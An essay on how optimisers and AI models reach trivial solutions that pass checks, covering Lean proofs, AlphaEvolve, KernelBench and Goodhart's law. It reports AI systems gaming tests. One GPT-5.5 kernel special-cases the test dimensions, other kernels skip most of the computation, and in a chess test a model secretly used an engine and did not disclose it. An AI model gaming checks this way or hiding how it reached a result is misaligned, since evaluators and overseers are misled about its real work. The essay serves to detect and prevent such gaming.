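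Part of a requirement can also have no effect in any possible system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a vehicle that must, at some moment in the first ten seconds, either exceed a speed of 100 or be at most ten seconds away from exceeding 80. A vehicle that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80 at that moment, so the first option never affects whether the vehicle meets the requirement. The paper calls such requirements inherently vacuous. A program can miss the redundancy if it treats the two speed conditions as unrelated symbols.

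### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In program synthesis, a program constructs a controller that is guaranteed to meet the requirement, whereas model checking only checks a finished design. Few controllers can do their job in every environment, so the requirement usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the controller provides these guarantees".

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver parcels through a corridor, and the engineers require that if the corridor is clear again and again, the robot delivers again and again. A controller can satisfy this requirement by parking the robot in the corridor for ever. The corridor is then never clear, so the assumption is false and the requirement holds without a single delivery. In the formula p(1 − q), the controller has set p to zero.

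One repair is to state the assumption only about things the robot can't affect, such as whether people and other vehicles leave the corridor clear. The parked robot then violates the requirement, because the corridor is clear and no parcel arrives. This isn't always possible, because some assumptions have to mention the robot, such as "whenever the robot rings, somebody opens the door".

Another repair keeps the assumption but requires that the environment still be able to meet it in every situation the controller brings about. Parking in the corridor breaks this rule. The robot is still excused if other vehicles block the corridor, as the engineers intended.

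### Theorems with impossible hypotheses

A mathematical theorem also has the form "if the hypotheses hold, the conclusion holds". If the hypotheses contradict each other, p is 0 in every case and any conclusion follows.

This matters more now that computers check proofs that nobody can read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but people still have to judge whether that statement and its definitions mean what they intended.

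*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of competition problems translated into Lean. The problem concerns an infinite word, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with minimal period N. Every word has a period of zero, since shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. The Lean version mistranslated the condition that N is minimal so that it conflicted with this fact, and no word could satisfy the hypotheses. A model derived a contradiction from them, which would have proved any statement, including 1 = 2, and used it to prove the theorem without reasoning about the problem. Lean worked correctly, and the benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the statement.

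Contradictions can be harder to see when each hypothesis looks reasonable on its own. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of formula 7.13.5 in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The Lean statement passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary language. A later review of the proof found that a hypothesis about the completeness of the list of zeros contradicted another about their order. The project now also tests, much as model checkers do, whether the proof still works when the conclusion is replaced with a meaningless placeholder.

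A mistranslated conclusion is easier to notice than contradictory hypotheses. *Ax-Prover* (2025) gives an example from another dataset, in which the conclusion required four primes to add up to 190 although the hypotheses allowed only a total of 17. The statement is unprovable, and the system proved its negation instead. False conclusions therefore make a prover look worse than it is, whereas contradictory hypotheses make it look better.

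Research mathematics has the same problem when a proof relies on published results that nobody has yet checked in Lean. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, assumed such results. If one of them is false as written in Lean, the main theorems hold vacuously. One published statement did turn out to be wrong, and one Lean statement did not match its source. The team then began proving the assumed results in Lean, one by one.

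The paper also argues that its theory is unlikely to be vacuous because comparing the Lean code with the manuscript exposed small errors in the manuscript. This is reasonable evidence that the proofs do not exploit a contradiction, but it doesn't rule one out. It is also possible that no geometric object satisfies the definitions. Constructing known examples in Lean would exclude that possibility, but the team had not done so.

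Sometimes a problem is vague, and a proof settles only one reading of it. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős problem 728 by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that it was unclear whether Erdős had meant the version Aristotle proved. The proof had real content, but participants in an online forum agreed that the intended version was a different one. The next day, Barreto asked another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, to extend the argument to that version. The problem now counts as fully solved.

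*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof of an encoded or weakened statement does not by itself settle the intended conjecture. Some projects now try to prevent this mismatch. When a problem is ambiguous, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) chooses the version closest to the spirit of the original, which is usually the hardest. *AIProver* (2026) tells its model not to add hypotheses that make a statement trivial.

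The checker can also be at fault. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed Lean in July 2026 because of a bug that has since been fixed.

### Polygons whose vertices merge

In a numerical search, optimising the score can lead to a degenerate object. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind. In AlphaEvolve, a language model revises programs that look for mathematical objects, and an evaluator scores what they find. The experiments covered 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

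Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's search sometimes moved towards stable, trivial solutions, and that avoiding this depended on the evaluator's design. AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes, such as when an evaluator checked a condition only at selected points although it should hold everywhere. For example, the function −sin²(πx) is zero at every whole number and negative everywhere else, so a check at whole numbers alone would accept it as never negative.

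A specific safeguard was described for AlphaEvolve's work on a question of Paul Erdős. He asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a counterexample, which would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far from it.

The evaluator first scales the polygon so that its greatest width is 1. For each vertex, it sorts the distances to all the other vertices and picks the four consecutive distances that are closest together. The error is the largest ratio between one of these distances and their mean, with the larger number on top. The evaluator divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, and takes the minimum over the vertices as the polygon's score. (As printed, the error for four equal distances is 1, not 0, so the mismatch is the amount above 1. The minimum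 picks out the worst vertex only if a larger mismatch counts as a lower score.)

A polygon with 12 vertices shows why the division is needed. Its vertices form three groups of four, each replacing one corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The vertices in each group are spaced a small distance h apart on an arc centred on the previous corner. The polygon is convex, and every vertex has four others at nearly the same distance. The mismatch is at most about 1.1h², because each vertex is roughly h from the corner it replaces, and the directions to the four others also differ by roughly h.

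At h = 0.01 the mismatch is about 0.0001, and at h = 0.001 it is about 0.000001. Without the division, a search could get arbitrarily close to a perfect score by drawing the vertices together, even though this would only turn the polygon back into a triangle. Dividing by h² leaves a value slightly above 1 however small h is, whereas dividing by h would leave a value that still shrinks with h. In the two-sensor example, the equivalent is dividing D by g², which leaves only the drift error. If the evaluator used the printed error, which never falls below 1, short sides would be penalised even more.

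AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians had already constructed, but none in which every vertex has four. Georgiev and colleagues say the division prevented naive attempts to cheat, but they give no results without it for this problem.

Other problems in the collection needed similar protection. One is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the distances between their axes. The search could exploit rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to lie within a cube 100 units wide. Under this rule, the search reached a loss of around 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders, an arrangement mathematicians had already proved possible, but could not get below 0.003 for eight. In another problem,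 about points that form no convex polygon of a given size, the evaluator gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three lay almost on a line.

### GPU programs that skip the computation

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out a computation on a graphics processor. KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a language model tries to write kernels that run faster than PyTorch, a standard software library. For each task, the benchmark runs the kernel and a reference PyTorch program on random inputs, checks that their outputs agree, and reports how many times faster the kernel is. A kernel that does almost nothing is extremely fast, so the reported speedup is meaningful only if the check catches kernels that skip the computation.

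Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested five model configurations on the first 60 tasks, each a single operation. They used a low-precision number format called bf16, for which KernelBench allows errors of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the kernel's output. If the kernel outputs only zeros, the percentage adds nothing, and the zeros pass whenever every correct value is at most 0.01. This was true of four tasks:

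| Task | Largest correct value | Zeros pass with a tolerance of 0.01 | Zeros pass with a tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | yes | no |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | yes | no |

(KernelBench uses the smaller tolerance for ordinary 32-bit numbers.)

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. In this task each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical fraction is about 0.0000025, which is 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

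Two kernels in the experiments passed the softmax check with wrong answers. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 entries, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its values were still only around 0.001, well below the tolerance. It scored a speed-up of 1.741×, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×. They investigated it because moving data in and out of memory takes most of the time in this task, which makes such a speed-up physically impossible. KernelBench's check for cheating detects calls to existing libraries, and neither kernel made any.

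Agarwal and colleagues then excluded the four tasks and rechecked every claimed speed-up, using relative errors, the share of the output written, and known properties such as rows that add up to 1. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the remaining 56 tasks. It had confirmed speed-ups on 22, with a median of 1.235× and a maximum of 3.057×. The best open-weight model was correct on 30.4% and had three confirmed speed-ups.

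The flaw is easy to reproduce by accident. When the same researchers built their own 12-task benchmark, the largest correct output in one task was 0.0125, just above the tolerance. They changed the starting values, after which the largest correct output in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

**Tasks whose correct answer is always zero.** Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found three tasks among the chains of several operations where the reference itself always outputs zero:

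- One task normalises the values in each group by subtracting their mean, and then averages the results. The average of values with their mean removed is zero.
- Another reduces each row to its largest value, and then subtracts the mean of the row. The row now contains only one number, so the task subtracts that number from itself.
- The third replaces every positive value with zero, and then every negative value with zero.

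Each chain starts with a compute-heavy convolution or matrix multiplication that has no effect on the output. A kernel that skips it and returns zeros can score between 30× and 200× and still be correct for every input. Zhang and colleagues ran all 250 references with different random seeds and input ranges, found no others with a constant output, and removed these three.

One KernelBench task applies ReLU, which changes only negative numbers, to inputs between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if its dimensions match those in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and otherwise runs a correct ReLU. The kernel's 374× speed-up was the highest in the benchmark.

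Zhang and colleagues regard the shortcut as deliberate because it applies only to the dimensions used in the test. The model had these dimensions because the prompt included the test inputs. Tests with other dimensions would not have exposed the shortcut, since the kernel computes correct results for them.

They therefore kept the dimensions and changed the values, testing each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The ReLU shortcut fails on the negated inputs. But negated inputs would not be enough on their own, as a single value shows:

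| Kernel | Output for 0.5 | Output for −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ReLU | 0.5 | 0 |
| Returns its input | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Returns zero | 0 | 0 |

A checker that tests a ReLU kernel only on negative inputs will pass one that always returns zero, and one that returns its input unchanged will pass if all the test inputs are positive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend test inputs that affect the output, and give negative inputs to ReLU as an example of inputs that don't. They estimate that limited test inputs led KernelBench to overstate the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

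Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated seven models with five attempts per task. They also made the comparison fairer by enabling TF32, a standard PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication. The average speed-up for GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

Most of that drop came from the faster baseline rather than from catching shortcuts. On chains of operations, the baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the extra tests lowered it only to 0.85×. The tests mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. The averages are geometric means, so one score of 374× among 100 tasks raises the average by only about 6%.

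A kernel can also fail the extra tests without having taken a shortcut. One kernel by GPT-5.5 computed a variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers. This was accurate enough for inputs between 0 and 1, but produced errors of up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger. Among the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, two language models and a manual review found four shortcuts that the tests had missed. These shortcuts disappeared when the models that had written the kernels wrote new ones without seeing the test inputs.

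### Switched off by the search or by the test

A trivial solution can pass because the search switched off a part of the system, or because the test never measured that part. To tell which, one can take a solution that does the intended work, deliberately break that part, and rerun the test. If the broken solution still passes, the test doesn't measure the part. In the two-sensor example, this distinguishes a drift correction switched off by a zero gain from one that the test misses because it only takes readings at t = 0.

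| Case | What to break | Does the checker notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | the deliveries | yes |
| Convex polygon | the equal distances | yes |
| System without requests | the grants | no |
| CombiBench theorem | the conclusion | no |
| Softmax with a tolerance of 0.01 | almost all the output | no |
| ReLU with positive inputs | the treatment of negative numbers | no |
| Tasks that always output zero | the convolution or multiplication | no |

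When the checker detects the trivial solution, as with the robot and the polygon, more data would not help, and the designers have to stop the search from reaching that solution. Better data can sometimes help when the checker misses it. Adding negative inputs restores the missing part of the ReLU test, and including requests would show whether the system grants them. But no input can help with the three tasks that always output zero, because the reference gives the same answer for every input.

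The two causes can also combine. A correct output and an almost empty one both passed the softmax tolerance, so only speed separated the kernels, and the one with the almost empty output was faster. The small penalty λg² broke the tie in the same way in the two-sensor example.

A benchmark can measure the intended ability on some tasks and not on others. In τ-bench, AI agents handle requests from airline customers, and some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses also passes these tasks. That agent passed 38% of all airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

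## Is this Goodhart's law?

A benchmark that an empty response can pass and a calibration that a zero gain can satisfy both look like cases of Goodhart's law. The argument for classing them that way has four premises:

1. The metric stands in for something the designers want.
2. A trivial solution scores at least as well as the intended one.
3. Optimisation selects the trivial solution.
4. The trivial solution does not give the designers what they want.

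Whether the conclusion follows depends on how broadly one reads the law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the designers' true order of preference, and links the resulting failures to Goodhart's law. On that reading, the four premises are enough. Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition requires that optimisation cause a statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse.

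### The four varieties

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen. In the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise follow identical bell curves centred on zero, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. The two-sensor example has no such noise, because the disagreement D equals sensor B's error exactly while g = 1.

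In the extremal variety, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for. The two-sensor example fits this variety only partly. The relationship between D and the true error does change as g moves away from 1, but D is also zero at the intended solution, so an extreme score does not by itself show that the solution is wrong.

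The causal variety of Goodhart's law covers cases where an intervention breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal, as when a row of windmills slows the wind that the planners measured. One subtype, metric manipulation, is the closest match. A teacher who alters grades changes the metric without changing what pupils have learned. Similarly, an optimiser that lowers g reduces D without correcting any drift. The match is imperfect because altered grades leave the learning intact, whereas a zero gain also ruins the readings.

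*Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, uses the old story of Soviet nail factories to explain why a proxy can be safe for one decision and unsafe for another. The planners judge output by the number of nails. Extra machines affect the output's value only through that number, so it is a good guide to how many machines to buy. A smaller mould also raises the number, but it makes the nails too small to use. In the two-sensor example, D ranks values of b correctly at g = 1, because b affects accuracy only through the disagreement that D measures. The gain g also affects accuracy by moving both readings away from the signal, which D does not measure.

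The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires a second agent with its own goals. In one version, the agent finds a cause that the designers assumed was constant and changes it to raise the metric. The gain fits that description, but gradient descent has no goal other than the objective. A language model that tailors a GPU kernel to the test's dimensions is a more plausible example of the adversarial form.

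### Whether a correlation broke down

The central banks Goodhart described had observed a link between money and income, and the link failed after they relied on it. The two-sensor example seems different, because the formula for D gave g = 0 a perfect score before anyone ran a search. One could therefore say that the designers chose the wrong formula.

A correlation depends on which cases are included. If the engineers hold g at 1 and try different values of b, the correlation between D and sensor B's error is exactly 1. If they leave the drift uncorrected and try gains spread evenly between 0 and 1, D is proportional to g² and sensor A's error to (1 − g)², and the correlation between them is −0.875. D therefore measured error well over the settings the designers had in mind but badly over those the optimiser could reach.

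*Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this point in its definition of reward hacking, the reinforcement learning term for high proxy reward with poor true results. A reward is a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. D is therefore a proxy, and g = 0 a hack, if the base policy is to hold g at 1 and try moderate values of b, but D is not a proxy if the base policy is to vary only the gain.

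In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a narrower meaning, in which optimising the proxy must first improve the true result and then worsen it. They trained agents in small simulated environments on rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts, and saw this pattern in 19.3% of experiments. The search that starts at g = 0.3 and b = 0 does not show the pattern, because the errors of both sensors grow from the first step. The pattern does appear when the small penalty λg² is added and the search starts at g = 1. The average squared error of the two sensors first drops from 0.21 to about 0.03 as the search corrects the drift, then climbs towards 4.67 as the gain shrinks.

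*Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes testing for such breakdowns by tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a sliding window of recent outputs. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a fall towards zero or below is a warning. The search from g = 0.3 would have no healthy phase, so there would be no such fall to detect.

### How much pressure it takes

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports agreement in the literature on proxies that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives an example in which a learned verifier picks the best of N candidate answers. The true reward peaked at around N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising. With a verifier that executed the candidates, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83.

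When a gain of zero ties with the alternatives, an optimiser can choose it without any optimisation pressure, because it already scores as well as any of them at the first comparison. Some trivial solutions involve no optimisation against the checker at all. For example, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, although nobody had tuned it.

Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a threshold, where the designers accept every state that scores at least c. A program that stops at the first perfect score applies such a threshold, and so does a checker that returns "pass", so selection does occur, even if it takes little effort. This is only a partial reply, because it fails where nobody selects anything. The airline tasks were poor measures of an agent's ability before anybody targeted them, and "invalid test" describes them better than Goodhart's law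 does.

The difference affects what designers should do. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. This would help with the penalised search from g = 1, which passes through a good calibration on its way to zero, but not with the search from g = 0.3.

The fourth premise is false whenever zero is the right answer, so the argument does not apply in those cases. One example is the two public displays that only had to agree with each other.

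### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Several formal results describe when optimising a proxy does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that people value. True utility rises with every attribute, but the proxy depends on only some. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a resource limit prevents all of them from being high at once. The paper proves that if optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards.

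Their example is a system that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts in the state shown in the first row:

| State | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
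|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because a small loss of well-being brings a large gain in ad revenue. The best possible state comes partway through the optimisation, but the proxy keeps rising beyond it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state may still be good when the missing attributes are at their minimum. They therefore add a condition, compactness, under which pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or bad. Optimising an incomplete proxy can then make utility arbitrarily low if the lower bound of a missing attribute is low enough.

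Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique, finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold whether optimising the proxy makes things worse or better. Suppose two features x and y are non-negative, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ at most 20, and true utility is x + y while the proxy is x. Optimising the proxy ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of about 4.25. That is worse than a start at x = y = 3, which has a utility of 6, but better than a start at x = y = 2, which has a utility of 4, and the condition holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can fail for those functions too.

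Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every possible state that minimises that feature is worse than the current one. Optimising the proxy must then end in a loss. This condition is more plausible, but it already includes much of what it is meant to explain, and checking it requires comparing the true value of different states, which people use proxies to avoid.

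The theorem about missing attributes assumes that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another, so it does not cover a tie. In the noiseless two-sensor example, the readings at g = 1 and b = 0.5 are both true and agree perfectly, so lowering the gain g cannot improve the score. With noisy sensors, lowering g always improves the expected score, so the best solution is at zero, as it is for the missing attributes in the theorem.

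When several states tie for the top score, Neth suggests judging the proxy by the worst of them. If g can range from 0 to 1, the worst state with a perfect score is at g = 0.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to do no harm. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

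Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable. A plan that scores higher than another on this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so even if it skips the kitchen, it is worth at least as much to the owner.

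However, the second proxy also gives its top score to a robot that never cleans the kitchen, so a pair can be unhackable even when the proxy ties a worse plan with the best one. A reward that is the same for every policy is also unhackable, although optimising it achieves nothing. The definition therefore does not rule out such ties. The objective D is hackable because it ranks g = 0 above the untuned sensors at g = 1 and b = 0, while the true error ranks them the other way round. D's tie between the two perfect solutions does not make it hackable.

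Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every way of randomising between actions, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to one direction of improvement. If two directions differ, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If the list of policies is finite, there is always a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

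### Errors with heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, study how hard one can safely select. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy that is independent of it. The result depends on how often the discrepancy takes very large values:

- If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero, but very slowly.
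- If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy is exponential, the correlation reaches zero beyond some point. Further selection is useless but harmless, which they call the weak Goodhart's law.
- If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, where huge values are much more common, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative and further selection does harm. This is the strong law.

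For power-law discrepancies, the suggested minimum share of candidates to select is √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At ρ = 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell curves, a correlation of 0.99 would remain useful down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for language models trained on learned rewards. Such training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the reward's errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty can raise usefulness without limit. The two reward models tested in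 the paper appeared to be light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. The two-sensor example can still fail even though its score is bounded, with D = 0 as the best possible value. The important quantity there is the share of solutions with perfect scores that are worthless, which was about 99% in the random search with one gain and three drift corrections.

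### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy has to convey about what its designers want. In their model, a capable agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the best proxy score, where the score depends only on outcomes. To keep the expected true reward at or above a safety threshold v, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

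(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

Here u is roughly the expected true reward from optimising an unrelated objective, and p is the highest probability that any one outcome is attainable. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach the designers' preferred outcome, so the proxy must also rank many alternatives correctly.

With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of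 similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive.

Trivial solutions differ from the failures in this model. Marklund and colleagues associate catastrophe with great competence and find that simple or random behaviour is safe, whereas setting a gain to zero takes no competence. They also note that designers can usually patch an objective once they have identified a failure, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A zero gain is among the easiest failures to list, and excluding it takes very little information.

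Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcomes. They call a proxy catastrophic if every sufficiently strong optimiser of it ends at the lowest possible true value. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, because it might give its highest score to the worst state. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also misjudge all of them, since an optimiser might otherwise choose one, so with nine perfect states it must be wrong about at least ten states.

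A tie with the intended solution is therefore not catastrophic in this sense. Sensor noise breaks the tie, and every strong optimiser of the expected disagreement then ends near g = 0. This still meets only a weaker version of the definition, in which the true value falls to a stated level, because a large gain would produce even bigger errors than g = 0 does.

Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can fail even if it includes every attribute. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weighs them wrongly, could sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. They stress that their theorems show only that such proxies exist and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

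### Objections to the theory

Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Critics object that neural networks mostly do not behave like this. Most of their parameters stay moderate, and in theory, as networks with a standard choice of starting weights get wider, the average change in a parameter during training approaches zero.

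But the variables in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem are features of the world, not a network's weights, and many small changes in weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. The objection is also weaker for trivial solutions, because zero is not an extreme value for a weight. An encoder can give every input the same output without any of its weights becoming large.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) raises a different objection, that researchers should separate failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a stated one. In an earlier chess test, the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure "your ability" and that only a win would score. Hoang repeated the test 20 times, and each time the model used a chess engine without disclosing it in its final answer. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", the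 model used the engine in 1 of 10 games and lost the other 9.

There were few runs, and Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt before choosing which to test further. The commenter Brendan Long replies that a system that depends on such exact wording is dangerous anyway, because people need to know beforehand whether it will do what they mean. Whether a system knowingly broke a rule matters for judging a language model's conduct, but not for classifying a collapse in gradient descent, because gradient descent cannot knowingly break one.

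### How the intent gets lost

In the two-sensor example, the engineers' intent disappears over several steps.

Designers want true readings but ask for agreement, which is only a proxy for them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small confusion of this kind can have large effects. In its main example, the proxy gives a large reward for reaching the final goal and a small one for an intermediate step. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state, so it earns a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever.

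The engineers then measure agreement with D, whose formula doesn't require the readings to track the signal. D also improves when both readings shrink.

The data cannot supply what is missing, because no reading is paired with a true temperature. Noise also gives lower gains a small, unintended advantage.

Finally, the engineers define the search space, which includes a gain of zero. They expect the gain to stay near 1, but they do not write this expectation down anywhere the optimiser can use it. The table shows which settings are perfect under each combination of objective and search space, with the true error measured over both sensors:

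| Adjustable | Perfect by disagreement, D | Perfect by true error |
|---|---|---|
| b only, with g = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| b and g | b = 0.5 with any g, or g = 0 with any b | b = 0.5 and g = 1 |

The formula is harmless while the gain is fixed, and an adjustable gain would be harmless if the engineers could measure the true error. The optimiser can meet its metric by setting g = 0 only when the formula is combined with an adjustable gain. One engineer may pick D while the gain is fixed, which is not a mistake, and a colleague who later makes the gain adjustable may see no reason to question a formula that has always worked.

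## Detecting an inert parameter and ruling it out

The colleague who makes the gain adjustable can find the problem before running any search by computing D at g = 0. This gives the zero baseline, the score the trivial solution receives. Here it is 0, the best possible score, so a low D is not evidence of a good calibration.

### Scoring the trivial solution first

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn this calculation into a rule. They evaluate language-model agents for business software, including one that translates programs from the Oracle database system to another called PostgreSQL. Before relying on a metric f, they score an agent that does nothing, a₀, and a working reference agent, a₁, and require that

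f(a₀) + ε ≤ f(a₁),

where ε is a positive margin. They do not use a metric that fails as a headline result or let an optimiser pursue it. In the two-sensor example f would be −D, since less disagreement is better. The collapsed and intended solutions both score 0, so D fails for every ε.

Two of the team's own metrics also failed. One counted the translated programs that PostgreSQL accepted, but PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the things it refers to exist, which made about 78% of the acceptances uninformative. The other compared what the original and translated programs printed, and treated two empty outputs as identical. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 programs, so an empty translation would score at least 0.55 on them. An empty translation beat the real agent on every headline metric the team had published until then.

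The calculation also exposes plain mistakes in a scoring program. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The scoring program marked the submission invalid but still gave it a perfect score. The paper recommends giving credit only to submissions that pass the validity check.

A high zero baseline can be a false alarm, because doing nothing is sometimes correct. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, and Zhu and colleagues put the share at 6%. An agent that rightly refuses a request also leaves the database unchanged, so deleting all such tasks could stop the benchmark from testing refusals. Designers can keep the tasks and report the do-nothing agent's score beside every other score.

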